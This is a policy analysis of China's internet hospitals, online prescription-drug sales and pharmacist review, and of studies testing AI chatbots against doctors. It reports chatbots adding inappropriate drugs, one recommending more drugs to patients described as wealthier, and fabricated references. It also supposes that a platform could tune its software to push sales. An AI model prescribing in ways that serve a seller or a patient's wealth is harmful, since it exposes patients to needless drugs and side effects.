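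Four years later, skin disease is one of three specialties in China's first official trial of online first visits. The National Health Commission approved a one-year pilot in Beijing from January 2026, and the first consultations began on 1 February. The pilot covers only two hospitals, Beijing Children's Hospital and the Capital Institute of Pediatrics, and is limited to children with problems of growth and development, nutrition or the skin. Doctors in the pilot can make a first diagnosis and prescribe without seeing the child in person.

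*Initial online pediatric consultations offered* (Wang, 2026) reports that Beijing's health commission chose the specialties because they attract many families from outside the city and because it considers the risks of online diagnosis manageable. Paediatric specialists explained that children with these problems are usually stable, and that diagnosis depends heavily on questions and on what the doctor can see. One early user was a mother in Suzhou whose eight-year-old son had been growing slowly for half a year. Her local hospital had advised her to take him to a specialist in Beijing, about 1,000 kilometres away, but the online service let her get an initial assessment from home.

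The doctors must meet higher standards than those for online follow-ups. Every internet hospital doctor needs three years of independent clinical experience, but these doctors must also hold the rank of attending physician or higher and have at least a year's experience of online follow-ups. They must take a hospital training course and pass an assessment. Each hospital keeps a "whitelist" of approved doctors and updates it as their performance changes. A guardian must be with the child, and the duty to stop an unsuitable consultation still applies.

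In June 2026 the National Health Commission's pilot still covered the same two hospitals and three specialties, so it is tiny compared with the 130 million online consultations Wang reports for 2024. The commission plans to evaluate the pilot in December, so no results yet show whether the doctors missed anything important. But the insurance authority had started preparing prices for online first visits by January 2025, which suggests officials expect the service to spread if the evaluation goes well.

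The pilot weakens any claim that a first diagnosis always requires meeting in person, but it does not relax the limits on AI. The two hospitals offer an online pre-consultation, and a doctor from the whitelist still makes the diagnosis. The authorities made up for the lack of a physical examination by choosing low-risk conditions and experienced doctors. In principle, a regulator could test software in the same way, starting with a few conditions and requiring proof of competence for each.

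### A request for a weight-loss injection

The third reason is judgement about the individual patient. Lu Xi, who helps run the information centre at the People's Hospital of Hunan Province, told Zou that AI has limits in complex cases and in fitting a diagnosis to individual needs. Doctors contribute experience, instinct and attention to differences between people. He Qing of Hunan Chest Hospital said that medicine involves humanitarian concerns as well as knowledge and skill, and that doctors must consider what worries a patient.

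Mazdutide, a weight-loss injection sold in China as Xin'ermei, imitates a gut hormone that reduces appetite, as other GLP-1 drugs do. It can cause nausea and vomiting and, more rarely, pancreatitis, a serious inflammation of the pancreas. Patients normally need an assessment and continuing care from an obesity or metabolic clinic. Yet according to City News Service's *New Guidelines Take Aim at Online Prescription Drug Sales*, buyers on major shopping platforms do not always have to upload a prescription. They can instead click through a preset online consultation, get a digital prescription and complete the purchase.

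Two women could give identical answers on such a form. Both are 34 and report a weight just above the minimum on the drug's label, and neither takes any other medicine. The first has spent two years trying to lose weight with help from a clinic. She knows the weight may return when she stops the drug, and she can attend regular check-ups. The second wants to lose ten kilograms before a wedding in six weeks. When a doctor asks about past stomach trouble, she remembers a hospital stay for pancreatitis, which she left off the form because it asked only about current illnesses.

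A doctor might reasonably prescribe for the first woman and refuse the second. To decide, the doctor has to find out why each woman wants the drug now, what she has already tried, whether she is planning a pregnancy and whether she has ever had an eating disorder. The doctor also needs to check the reported weight, because a patient who wants a drug has a motive to round it up. Under Article 18, neither woman should be considered for an online prescription without a record of an earlier diagnosis.

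Article 29 of the Physicians Law requires a doctor's use of drugs to be safe, effective, economical and rational, and to follow the label. A doctor may depart from the label only in special circumstances, such as when no better treatment exists, and only with evidence that the use works and with the patient's explicit consent. A woman whose true weight is below the label's minimum would rarely meet these conditions. Article 31 forbids unnecessary treatment, even if the patient wants it.

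Han Xiaodong, an obesity surgeon at Shanghai Sixth People's Hospital, estimated that roughly 60 to 70 percent of the enquiries he and his colleagues receive about GLP-1 drugs come from people who are not suitable. Some expect one injection to solve everything, while others do not meet the clinical criteria and the drug could harm them. This is one surgeon's estimate, and people who contact obesity specialists may differ from those who shop on an app. But even if the share among online buyers were half as large, a preset consultation that approved nearly everyone would give the drug to many people who should not have it.

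However, Han's own explanation could also be used to argue for letting software make the decision. A program can check whether a patient meets the clinical criteria the same way at any hour, and an LLM can also ask about expectations, past illnesses and pregnancy. A tired doctor who approves the preset form in ten seconds does neither. On this view, the two women need a proper consultation, and it matters little whether a doctor or software conducts it.

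Much of that argument is sound. The problem on the shopping platforms is that no real consultation takes place, and a licence does not guarantee one. The remarks from Hunan are also not a test of what software can do. Lu and He made them in February 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. If software can reliably tell the two women apart, this reason becomes much weaker.

Accuracy would still not settle the whole decision. How much nausea and risk a patient should accept for a smaller waist depends on her values, which no test result can determine. But this does not clearly favour the doctor either, since the values are the patient's. A doctor can discuss them with her, and some patients will want to have that conversation with a person. This is a reason to offer patients a human doctor, but a weaker reason to require one in every case.

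### When the platform also sells the drug

Refusing the second woman costs the platform a sale. Online drug retail sales in China passed 80 billion yuan in 2025, up from more than 70 billion the year before, according to City News Service. JD Health earns most of its revenue from pharmacy sales, and other platforms also combine consultations with drug sales. For such a company, a consultation can be a service in itself or just the last step before a drug purchase.

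Article 24 of the 2022 rules is meant to keep this interest away from doctors. Under the National Health Commission's text, the personal income of medical staff may not be linked to drug revenue, and staff may not refer patients elsewhere, or tell them where to buy drugs or medical supplies, for personal gain. Article 21 has a related aim. It bans compiling prescription statistics for commercial purposes, because drug companies could use them to decide which doctors to reward. Yu Xinle, a deputy director of Zhejiang's health commission, told Yao that the rules were strict partly because they cut off drug kickbacks at the source.

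Article 24 offers only partial protection because it covers the income of individuals but not of companies, so one group may still own both the internet hospital and the pharmacy. It also does not forbid paying doctors per consultation. If nearly every consultation on a platform ends in a sale, a doctor who is paid this way and depends on the platform for patients has a reason to please both the patient and the platform, even though the fee does not depend on drug revenue.

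Software makes the conflict harder to control. A doctor who is improperly told to approve more injections can refuse, report it, or leave, and has a licence to protect. The company that controls an AI system can change how the system behaves without persuading anyone. It might lower the threshold for recommending a drug, list its own products first, or drop a question that leads many buyers to abandon their purchase. Any such change would affect every consultation at once, and each recommendation could still look medically defensible. Article 24 does little to prevent this because it regulates personal income, which a program doesn't have.

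Doctors also face commercial pressure, and the rules against kickbacks exist because some took them. Software is easier to test for this bias. An inspector can give it the same invented patient a thousand times, change only the brand of the drug in stock, and see whether the advice changes, which nobody can do with a doctor. A system that a public hospital controlled, with no share in drug sales, might well give more neutral advice than a doctor whose work comes from a pharmacy platform.

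This is a good argument for putting medical software under independent control, but not for letting a seller's own software prescribe. The doctor is an imperfect safeguard, but at present she is the only participant in the consultation who has a legal duty to put the patient's treatment ahead of the sale and who can be personally punished for failing to do so. The safeguard works only if she can refuse a sale without losing her income or her place on the platform.

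### Which reasons would better AI remove?

Some reasons for requiring a licensed physician depend on the quality of the AI software, but others would remain even if the software made fewer prescribing errors than the average online doctor and reliably sent patients to a hospital when they needed one. How close current systems come to this is an empirical question.

The argument from individual judgement would mostly fail, because it rests on the claim that doctors fit treatment to patients better than software does. The argument from missing information would support only a general limit on online care, and Beijing's pilot shows that regulators can change that limit for selected conditions.

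Accountability would still matter however low the error rate fell. At 130 million consultations a year, one serious error in every 100,000 would harm 1,300 patients. Someone would have to explain each error, compensate the patient and keep it from happening again. The law would have to change before a developer, or a hospital acting without a doctor, could take on that responsibility.

More capable AI could make commercial pressure worse. It would be better at identifying what a patient needs, but also at persuading her to buy what the platform wants to sell. Preventing this depends on who owns the system, who sets its goals and who can inspect it.

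Two reasons for requiring a doctor would remain even if AI improved. Someone must be accountable for the prescription, and someone must resist commercial pressure. A signature is enough for accountability, so a doctor who signs without reading gives the authorities someone to punish but does not protect the patient. To resist commercial pressure, the doctor must know enough about the case to see that a prescription is wrong, and be free to refuse it.

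## How well does AI diagnose and prescribe on its own?

Two of the reasons for requiring a doctor, individual judgement and the limits of consulting through a screen, are weaker if AI can diagnose and prescribe well. Researchers have tested this by scoring an AI's advice before any clinician corrects it. The AI was often better than doctors at diagnosing disease, but it was less reliable at choosing drugs and did poorly when members of the public had to describe a problem to it in their own words.

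### Actors with asthma and chest pain

Some of the evidence closest to Chinese practice comes from simulated patients. These are healthy people who learn a script and present the same illness to every doctor or chatbot, so the researchers know the right answer in advance.

*Quality safety and disparity of an AI chatbot in managing chronic diseases* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested ERNIE Bot 3.5, the free version of Baidu's general-purpose LLM, with two simulated patients between December 2023 and April 2024. One patient had unstable angina, a form of chest pain that can lead to a heart attack, and the other had asthma. The researchers varied details such as age, wealth and insurance to make 64 versions of each case, and ran every version three times, each time in a new chat, for a total of 384 consultations. In February 2025 they added 40 consultations with each of two stronger models,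 OpenAI's GPT-4o and China's DeepSeek R1. They also sent simulated patients on 40 visits to primary-care doctors in Luohe, Henan province.

| | ERNIE Bot 3.5 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | Doctors in Luohe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 384 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Correct diagnosis | 77.3% | 92.5% | 100% | 25% |
| At least one correct drug | 94.3% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| At least one unnecessary test | 91.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 35% |
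| At least one inappropriate drug | 57.8% | 67.5% | 60% | 20% |
| Drugs per consultation | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 0.65 |

All three chatbots found the right diagnosis at least three times as often as the doctors did. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 also took better histories, covering 53 and 65 percent of the essential checklist, compared with 37 percent for the doctors and 20 percent for ERNIE Bot.

The scoring somewhat favoured the chatbots, because an answer counted as correct if any of its diagnoses was right, and chatbots tend to list several. When only the first diagnosis counted, ERNIE Bot's score fell from 77.3 to 55.5 percent, still more than twice the doctors' score.

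A larger experiment in Henan, *Patient-Facing AI Chatbots vs Primary Care Physicians*, used the same two illnesses and 248 visits to doctors. DeepSeek R1's first diagnosis was right in 87.5 percent of consultations, GPT-4o's in 76.2 percent and the doctors' in 30.6 percent. The doctors recognised asthma in fewer than one visit in twenty. The simulated patients also rated the chatbots 0.7 to 0.8 points higher for patient-centred care, on a scale from one to four.

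The doctors in both experiments worked in primary care, where training is often weaker than in the big hospitals behind most internet hospitals. But doctors on consultation platforms have also had mixed results with simulated patients. Southern Medical University's *Anonymous Standardized Patient Visit Feedback Reports* gave individual doctors on two platforms, WeDoctor and Haodaifu, the results of test visits in 2023. On average the doctors asked 18 percent of the questions that guidelines recommend, and 48 percent of them got the diagnosis fully right. One doctor correctly suspected depression in a woman who had given birth 50 days earlier and referred her to psychiatry, but did not ask whether she had thought of harming herself or the baby.

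The illnesses differed from those in Henan, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. Still, a hospital could reasonably prefer DeepSeek R1 to many of these doctors for a first guess at the diagnosis.

However, an internet hospital seldom needs to make an initial diagnosis. Its follow-up patients already have one, and it would have to send someone with unstable angina to a physical hospital at once. In a follow-up, the doctor mainly checks whether anything has changed and chooses the treatment, and the chatbots did worse at choosing treatment.

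### A correct diagnosis with the wrong drugs

ERNIE Bot recommended a correct drug in 94.3 percent of consultations and an inappropriate one in 57.8 percent. The figures overlap because Si and colleagues counted a prescription as correct if it contained at least one drug from the guidelines, whatever else was on the list. A longer list is more likely to include both a correct drug and an inappropriate one, and ERNIE Bot's longest had 14 drugs.

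ERNIE Bot's two percentages add up to 152, so at least 52 percent of its consultations must have produced both a correct drug and an inappropriate one. DeepSeek R1 diagnosed all 40 cases correctly and suggested a correct drug in each, but in 24 of them it also suggested an inappropriate drug.

If a chatbot advised the woman with high blood pressure to continue her enalapril and take potassium for her leg cramps, it would get full marks for the diagnosis and for including a correct drug. However, taking the two together could put her in hospital.

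Advice counted as "inappropriate" ranges from useless to dangerous. The scoring key for *Patient-Facing AI Chatbots vs Primary Care Physicians* lists aspirin as correct for unstable angina but as unnecessary or harmful for asthma, because it can set off severe attacks in some people with asthma. Theophylline, which opens the airways but can disturb the heart's rhythm, is listed as correct for asthma and wrong for angina. Ginkgo liquid is listed as wrong for both, though it would mostly waste the patient's money. Pursuit's *The promise and peril of AI chatbots in healthcare* reports that a wheezing patient in the study by Si and colleagues was sometimes advised to take antibiotics or have an expensive CT scan. The studies combine all inappropriate advice into one rate, so they do not show how many patients it would have injured.

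Doctors look much safer on this measure, but mainly because they prescribed so little. In the larger Henan experiment, doctors prescribed an inappropriate drug in 58 of 248 visits (23.4 percent). The published percentages for correct drugs suggest that they prescribed anything in only 65 visits. If so, nearly nine in ten of their prescriptions contained an inappropriate drug. Si and colleagues also found that the share of unnecessary drugs was about the same for chatbots and doctors. The chatbots' problem was how much they prescribed, since a patient who gets no drugs at least avoids side effects.

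Asking more questions did not prevent inappropriate prescribing. DeepSeek R1 took the fullest history in the Luohe comparison but added inappropriate drugs more often than ERNIE Bot, which took the shortest. Si and colleagues suggest that training data may favor exhaustive care, and that a chatbot faces no real consequences for excessive care. A doctor who prescribes six drugs may have to justify them to the patient, the pharmacist or an insurer.

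ERNIE Bot also recommended more drugs to patients who described their household as better off, an average of 4.45 compared with 3.73 for poorer patients. The researchers assigned wealth at random and kept the symptoms the same, so the difference came from the chatbot. On a platform that sells drugs, this bias would raise revenue.

Traditional Chinese medicine leaves more room for such errors, because one prescription may combine many herbs, each with its own dose. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five senior practitioners scored anonymised reports from LLMs and physicians on real cases. The study found discrepancies in herb choice, dosage and treatment strategy, as well as hallucinations and answers that followed a template. Template answers are a particular weakness in this tradition because it adjusts each formula to the patient.

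### Real patients at an American online clinic

The best result for AI in real online care comes from Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent-care clinic in the United States. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) covers 461 visits there in June and July 2024 by adults with respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms.

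The clinic's software, developed by K Health, uses several narrower models instead of an LLM. It combines these models, trained on records from a telehealth clinic, with rules based on guidelines. The software asks the patient about 25 questions in five minutes, reads the medical record, ranks possible diagnoses, and recommends drugs, tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient by video and makes the decision. Experienced doctors compared the software's initial recommendations with what the physician finally did.

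| Rating | AI | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The raters scored the AI and the physician equally in about two-thirds of visits, preferring the AI in 20.8 percent and the physician in 11.3 percent. The AI's lead was largest for urinary symptoms, where it scored higher in 40.8 percent of cases and lower in 9.2 percent. Physicians often treated a recurrent infection without ordering a urine test, or prescribed antibiotics for a viral illness. They did better than the AI when a patient's story changed between the questionnaire and the video call, or when the video revealed something the questionnaire had missed, such as thrush in the mouth.

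These results came from real patients with problems common in online care, and they are hard to reconcile with the claim that software cannot match a doctor's judgement. They are weaker evidence for autonomous use because of how the study selected visits. The researchers chose symptoms on which the software was already known to be accurate. When a patient's chance of needing the emergency department was neither low nor high, the software gave no other recommendations. This happened in 133 of the 639 visits with complete records, about one in five, and the researchers excluded those visits. An autonomous service would still need a way to handle such patients.

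The comparison also has weaknesses. The raters were K Health employees who knew which advice came from the AI. K Health also paid for the study, although academics at Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed it. The physicians could have read the AI's advice by scrolling down, so they can't be assumed to have worked without its help. Nobody followed the patients to see who recovered.

The study supports only the narrow claim that, for a short list of common complaints, software that withholds advice when its confidence is low can give initial advice about as good as a doctor's final decision, and perhaps better.

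### Members of the public at the keyboard

In an internet hospital, the patient supplies most of the information. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested how much this matters with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a medical scenario and imagined having the problem at home, then named the conditions that might explain it and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest could use whatever they normally would, which for most was a web search or their own knowledge.

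When the researchers gave the models the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases. The group without an LLM had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, because people often left out details the models needed. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and the missing symptoms came up later in only seven of those. People also failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered about two conditions per conversation, and only a third of those were correct.

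Even with perfect information, the models working alone chose the right course of action only 56.3 percent of the time. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2 percent of cases, about the same as the group without an LLM. This is the more worrying result for an internet hospital, which must recognise which patients should not be treated online.

The participants were healthy people reading from a page. Someone in real pain may describe it better, or may be too frightened to describe it well. The participants also had to lead the conversation, whereas AI pre-consultation software such as K Health's asks a set of questions in order. Better design might therefore recover some of the lost accuracy.

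### Exams, actors and real consultations

Exam results suggest that medical knowledge is no longer the main obstacle. *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash* reports that DeepSeek R1 correctly answered 192 of 200 questions from a German medical progress test. But a model can score well on an exam without knowing what to ask a patient, because the question writer has already chosen the facts that matter and usually listed the possible answers.

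A simulated patient reveals only the main complaint at first, so the test measures whether the chatbot can take a history and act on it. But the actor playing the patient remembers every symptom, answers consistently and has no opinion about the treatment. The scripts that Si and colleagues used also allowed a clear diagnosis from the history alone, which real illnesses often do not.

In a real consultation, the patient may forget the potassium supplement, deny a symptom she mentioned earlier or stop taking a drug that made her cough. The result depends on the whole exchange and what the patient does afterwards. Even the Cedars-Sinai study measured only part of this, because it rated the advice but did not follow the patients.

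Bean and colleagues tested whether exam questions and simulated patients predict how well people do when they use a chatbot. They picked 236 licensing-exam questions on the same conditions as their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while people using it scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario. When LLMs played the patients in place of the human participants, they got better results than the humans had, and their scores were only weakly related to the human ones. A company that tests its chatbot only on exam questions and simulated patients could therefore miss serious failures that occur when real people use it.

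### How many visits would reveal a rare error?

Average accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Two systems could each renew 10,000 blood-pressure prescriptions with 99.5 percent accuracy, making 50 mistakes each. The first system's mistakes might all be harmless, such as adding a vitamin that nobody needs. The second might make 45 harmless mistakes but also renew enalapril for five patients whose throats are starting to swell, which could kill them.

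In a study by Bean and colleagues, two participants sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain that needs emergency treatment. One was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. An accuracy score would record one right answer and one wrong one, and would count the error the same as a wrong answer about hay fever.

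Small studies are also likely to miss rare errors. If a serious error has probability *p* in each consultation, the chance of seeing none in *n* consultations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 3/*n*. So a study that finds no serious errors can rule out only error rates above about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence.

| Consultations without a serious error | Highest rate still plausible | Patients affected in 130 million consultations |
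|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 1 in 14 | about 9 million |
| 461 | about 1 in 150 | about 850,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 3,300 | about 39,000 |
| 300,000 | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1,300 |

The last column uses the number of online consultations China recorded in 2024. DeepSeek R1's perfect diagnostic score came from 40 consultations, so its true failure rate on those two scripts could be as high as 7 percent. The published confidence interval of 100 to 100 percent doesn't reflect this uncertainty. The calculation also assumes that future patients resemble the tested ones, but the study covered only two illnesses and can't show how the model performs on others.

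In the Cedars-Sinai visits, the AI appeared to make fewer serious errors than the physicians. Raters judged its advice potentially harmful in 2.8 percent of visits, compared with 4.6 percent for the physicians. But these rates are based on only about 13 potentially harmful cases for the AI and 21 for the physicians, after weighting, and their confidence intervals overlap (1.4 to 5.2 percent for the AI and 2.9 to 7.3 percent for the physicians). In about eight of the AI's 13 cases, the raters also judged the physician's decision potentially harmful, so having a doctor in the visit did not guarantee a safe outcome.

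Measuring patient outcomes takes even larger studies. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* compared clinicians with and without LLM assistance in a Kenyan trial of 9,691 patients. Treatment failed in about 2 percent of each group, but the trial was still too small to rule out a modest benefit from the assistance.

### Old models and new products

Almost all of these results come from models that their developers have since replaced. Bean and colleagues' February 2026 study tested models released in 2024. ERNIE Bot 3.5 dates from 2023 and DeepSeek R1 from January 2025. Current models may do considerably better, so ERNIE Bot's 77.3 percent is not a reliable estimate of medical AI's accuracy today.

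Progress has been uneven, though. *Quality and Accountability of ChatGPT in Health Care* tested GPT-3.5 in August 2023 on simulated patients with nine diseases. GPT-3.5's first diagnosis was right in 18 of 27 consultations, and 85 percent of consultations included an unnecessary or harmful drug. The newer models did better on both counts, but they were tested on fewer and different diseases. ERNIE Bot 3.5 and DeepSeek R1 can be compared more fairly because they faced the same two illnesses. Correct diagnoses rose from 77 percent with ERNIE Bot to 100 percent with DeepSeek, but the share of consultations with an inappropriate drug stayed at around 60 percent. A hospital would therefore need to test a new model's prescriptions separately from its diagnoses.

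Some tests of later models measure simpler tasks. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* asked three chatbots about a common skin disease and checked their references. The share of fabricated references ranged from 18 to 50 percent for ChatGPT and from 10 to 58 percent for DeepSeek. Claude gave no specific references for 70 percent of the questions. These results matter to a doctor who wants to check a suggestion before signing, but they do not show how well any of the three would choose a drug.

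Si and colleagues tested Baidu's general chatbot, not Ernie Health Manager, the health assistant Baidu markets to Chinese patients, which Caixin Global's *China's Tech Giants Burn Cash to Try to Dominate AI Health Care* (2026) lists among Afu's competitors. A company may have added drug databases, fixed questions or limits on what its health assistant can recommend. These could reduce over-prescribing, but a buyer would need evidence from the finished product.

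Trials with real patients have begun in China. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomised 2,069 patients at two health centres to use a chatbot called PreA on their own, use it with help from staff, or not use it. PreA took a history, offered a preliminary diagnosis, suggested tests and wrote a report for the specialist. It could interview patients without staff, but it then handed the case to the specialist and did not take over treatment. This is close to the AI pre-consultation that Chinese policy already encourages, so a good result would support wider use of pre-consultation but would not show whether software can prescribe.

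A fair test of autonomous prescribing would also need reliable data on how safely doctors practise online. Du and colleagues conclude that the effects of internet health care in Chinese public hospitals on diagnostic accuracy, adverse events and the referral of emergencies "remain insufficiently established".

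## Who reviews the prescription, and can AI do it?

In the Henan experiments, doctors and chatbots both recommended drugs that their patients should not have taken. In an internet hospital, the next person who can catch such a mistake is the pharmacist, who must review the prescription before anyone dispenses the drug. Since 2018, China's health regulator has allowed hospitals to use software for part of this review. In May 2026, the drug regulator told online pharmacies that AI may not do the review in a pharmacist's place.

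### What the pharmacist checks

A doctor chooses drugs to treat an illness, and a pharmacist then checks whether the patient can safely take them at the prescribed doses and in that combination. Because the pharmacist didn't make the diagnosis and has no stake in defending it, they may notice an error the doctor overlooked, such as a misplaced decimal point.

The National Health Commission set out how medical institutions should review prescriptions in a 2018 standard, *医疗机构处方审核规范*. It applies in full to hospitals of the second grade and above and to maternity and specialist institutions, while other institutions use it as a reference. Every prescription must pass three checks.

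| Check | What the pharmacist looks for | A prescription that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | A registered doctor with the right to prescribe this drug | An antibiotic from a doctor without antibiotic rights |
| Form | A valid signature, clear directions, no more than five drugs | Tablets to be taken "as directed" |
| Suitability | A drug that fits the diagnosis, dose, age, allergies and other medicines | Enalapril for a pregnant woman |

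Software can handle most of the first two checks by searching a register or counting the drugs. Suitability is harder to check because the pharmacist must compare Western drugs with traditional medicines as well as with each other, and a product's name may not reveal its ingredients. Xiaoke pills, a Chinese remedy for diabetes, contain glibenclamide, a Western drug that lowers blood sugar. A patient who takes them with another drug of the same family may develop dangerously low blood sugar, although the two products look unrelated on the prescription.

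The pharmacist cannot rewrite a prescription. If a drug seems unsuitable, the pharmacist tells the doctor and suggests a change, and the doctor either confirms the original or issues a new one. If the doctor refuses to change an irrational prescription, the pharmacist records the disagreement and sends the case to the hospital's prescribing audit. If the problem is serious or the prescription is a mistake, the pharmacist must refuse to dispense the drug, inform the doctor and report the case.

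In effect, the doctor can win an ordinary disagreement but cannot force a pharmacist to dispense a dangerous drug. The standard does not define the line between "unsuitable" and "seriously irrational". If a doctor prescribed potassium tablets to the woman on enalapril because a recent test showed low potassium, the pharmacist might accept the explanation and ask for another blood test. If her last potassium result was already high, the pharmacist should refuse.

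Software does not decide these disputes. The standard makes the pharmacist chiefly responsible for the review and allows an information system to "assist".

### Two pharmacists and two regulators

Two pharmacists may review an online prescription. The first works for the internet hospital and reviews the prescription after the doctor signs it. If the patient buys the drug from an outside pharmacy, a second pharmacist, employed there, reviews the prescription before the sale. Hunan's insurance agency requires both reviews for the prescriptions it covers.

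Hospital pharmacists and the licensed pharmacists (执业药师) employed by pharmacies belong to separate professional tracks. A hospital pharmacist holds a professional title within the health system and, under the 2018 standard, needs three years of dispensing experience and special training before reviewing prescriptions. A licensed pharmacist has passed a national examination and registered to practise.

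Health authorities inspect the quality of prescription review at the medical institutions they license, while drug regulators oversee pharmacies. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Provisions for Supervision and Administration of Online Drug Sales* (2022), the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), China's drug regulator, oversees online drug sales nationally. Under Article 3 of the Chinese text, provincial drug regulators oversee third-party platforms, such as a shopping app that hosts many pharmacies, and city and county regulators oversee the pharmacies' own online sales.

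Drug regulators have some authority in hospitals. National measures on drug quality that took effect in 2024 make medical institutions responsible for the quality of the drugs they buy, store and use, and put drug regulators in charge of supervising it. A drug regulator could therefore check whether a hospital kept its insulin cold, but the health authority is responsible for judging whether the hospital's pharmacist should have approved the insulin for a particular patient.

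The second pharmacist, at the shop, usually has the harder job because the shop may have little beyond the prescription itself, while a hospital's system is supposed to give its reviewer the patient's test results, medical history and allergies. *Risk Prevention and Countermeasures in the Process of Prescription Reviewed by Licensed Pharmacists* (2024) used Nanjing's regulatory records for 2021 to examine how the city's retail pharmacies reviewed prescriptions. It found that some pharmacists lacked the skill to review prescriptions and that there were too few registered pharmacists to meet demand. Pharmacies had no good way to verify that a prescription was compliant, and no proper regulatory system covered how internet hospitals and outside platforms issued and reviewed prescriptions. It also found that the interests of customers and companies could easily sway the review.

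Some regions have struggled to staff their pharmacies. Xinjiang's drug regulator said in 2025 that it was changing its pharmacist rules because licensed pharmacists could not cover every rural pharmacy, and those in post could not review prescriptions during all opening hours. From January 2026, every pharmacy in Xinjiang outside rural townships and villages must have a licensed pharmacist. Rural pharmacies may use other approved pharmacy staff until the end of 2030.

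With so few pharmacists and so many prescriptions, an online pharmacy has an obvious reason to let software do the review.

### The guidelines of May 2026

The NMPA issued its 42-article compliance guidelines for the online retail of prescription drugs, *处方药网络零售合规指南*, on 25 May 2026. According to Legal Daily's *处方药网售新规要求实名购药严禁人工智能替代审方* (2026), they target sales without a prescription, reviews that are mere formalities, and promotions that push people to buy.

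The guidelines are meant to restore the order that Cisema's *China Tightens Compliance Expectations for Online Prescription Drug Sales* (2026), a consultancy's summary, describes as "diagnosis first, prescription second, and drug sale third". A website must separate consultation, prescription, review and sale. Until the review is complete, it may not show the drug's leaflet, uses or dosage, because a shopper who knows what a drug treats could work out which symptoms to report.

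Wu Yiwen, a vice-dean of law at Wuhan University, told Legal Daily that the principle responds to platforms where the customer picks a drug, the platform then adds a prescription, and the review comes last as a formality. The preset consultation for a weight-loss injection follows much the same order. The pharmacist is then checking paperwork for a drug the customer has already chosen.

The guidelines also require an online pharmacy to employ enough licensed pharmacists for its range of products, its sales and the number of prescriptions they must review. The September 2025 draft was more exact, recommending a limit of 300 prescriptions a day for each reviewer, according to an AI-generated summary published with Caixin's *China Tightens Rules on Online Prescription Drug Sales* (2026). At that limit, a reviewer working eight hours without breaks would have an average of 96 seconds for each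 prescription.

Under the final text, companies should keep the daily number within a "reasonable range". This allows for differences between prescriptions, since renewing one familiar drug takes far less time than checking five drugs for a patient with kidney disease. But it is harder for inspectors to enforce than a fixed limit of 300, because a company could defend almost any number by saying that its software had made the pharmacists faster.

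Platforms must also check the companies that supply electronic prescriptions, and Cisema's summary includes a duty to detect and block both fraudulent and AI-generated prescriptions. The AI-generated ones will be difficult to detect, because "Enalapril, 10 mg, once daily" looks the same whether a doctor or a program wrote it. A platform would have to look for other signs, such as a prescription with no consultation behind it or a doctor who issues hundreds an hour. It is also unclear whether "AI-generated" covers a form that software fills in and a doctor corrects. Article 21 of the 2022 rules leaves that case open too.

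Article 17 bans gifts, prize draws, bundles and livestream promotions that encourage people to buy prescription drugs. When the patient is a minor, Article 18 requires the pharmacy to warn of the risks and, where necessary, stop the sale.

### How much AI do the guidelines bar?

News outlets described the ban on AI differently. Sixth Tone's *China Tightens Online Pharmacy Rules on AI Use and Prescriptions* (2026) reported that platforms cannot use AI to "review, approve, or renew prescriptions". Read literally, this would forbid even using a program to look for drug interactions. City News Service reported a narrower ban that still lets companies use AI tools, as long as licensed professionals remain responsible for checking prescriptions.

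Chinese newspapers support the narrower account. Legal Daily reported that only licensed pharmacists may review prescriptions and that AI may not do so on their behalf (代为实施). People's Daily (2026) described a strict ban on AI "replacing" human review (代替人工审方). Both phrases concern substitution, and a program that flags a drug interaction before a pharmacist examines the prescription does not replace the pharmacist.

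Wu expects platforms to adopt this arrangement, with AI assisting and a licensed pharmacist making the final decision. He accepts that AI is already quite accurate, but points out that it can still hallucinate and produce a plausible review containing a fatal error.

Jiang Yang, a lawyer in Hunan, also describes AI as an auxiliary tool, but considers it an illegal AI review if AI does the screening and the pharmacist reviews the prescription only as a formality. Jiang warns that companies would also be at risk if they rented a pharmacist's licence for someone else to use or failed to keep complete logs of each review.

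On this reading, the same software can be legal in one pharmacy and illegal in another, depending on whether the pharmacist reads the prescription and is prepared to reject it. The guidelines therefore have the same problem as the rules for doctors, since a careful approval and a nominal review can both end with one click.

### Guidance backed by a binding decree

Sixth Tone notes that the guidelines are not law, although industry officials expect them to make violations easier to identify, prove and punish. The binding text is the State Administration for Market Regulation's 2022 decree, a departmental rule. Article 9 requires online sellers to ensure that prescriptions are genuine and that buyers give their real names, as Health News explains. Article 10 assigns prescription review to qualified pharmacists or other qualified pharmacy staff. Wu argues that high-speed AI review broke this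 article even before the guidelines came out.

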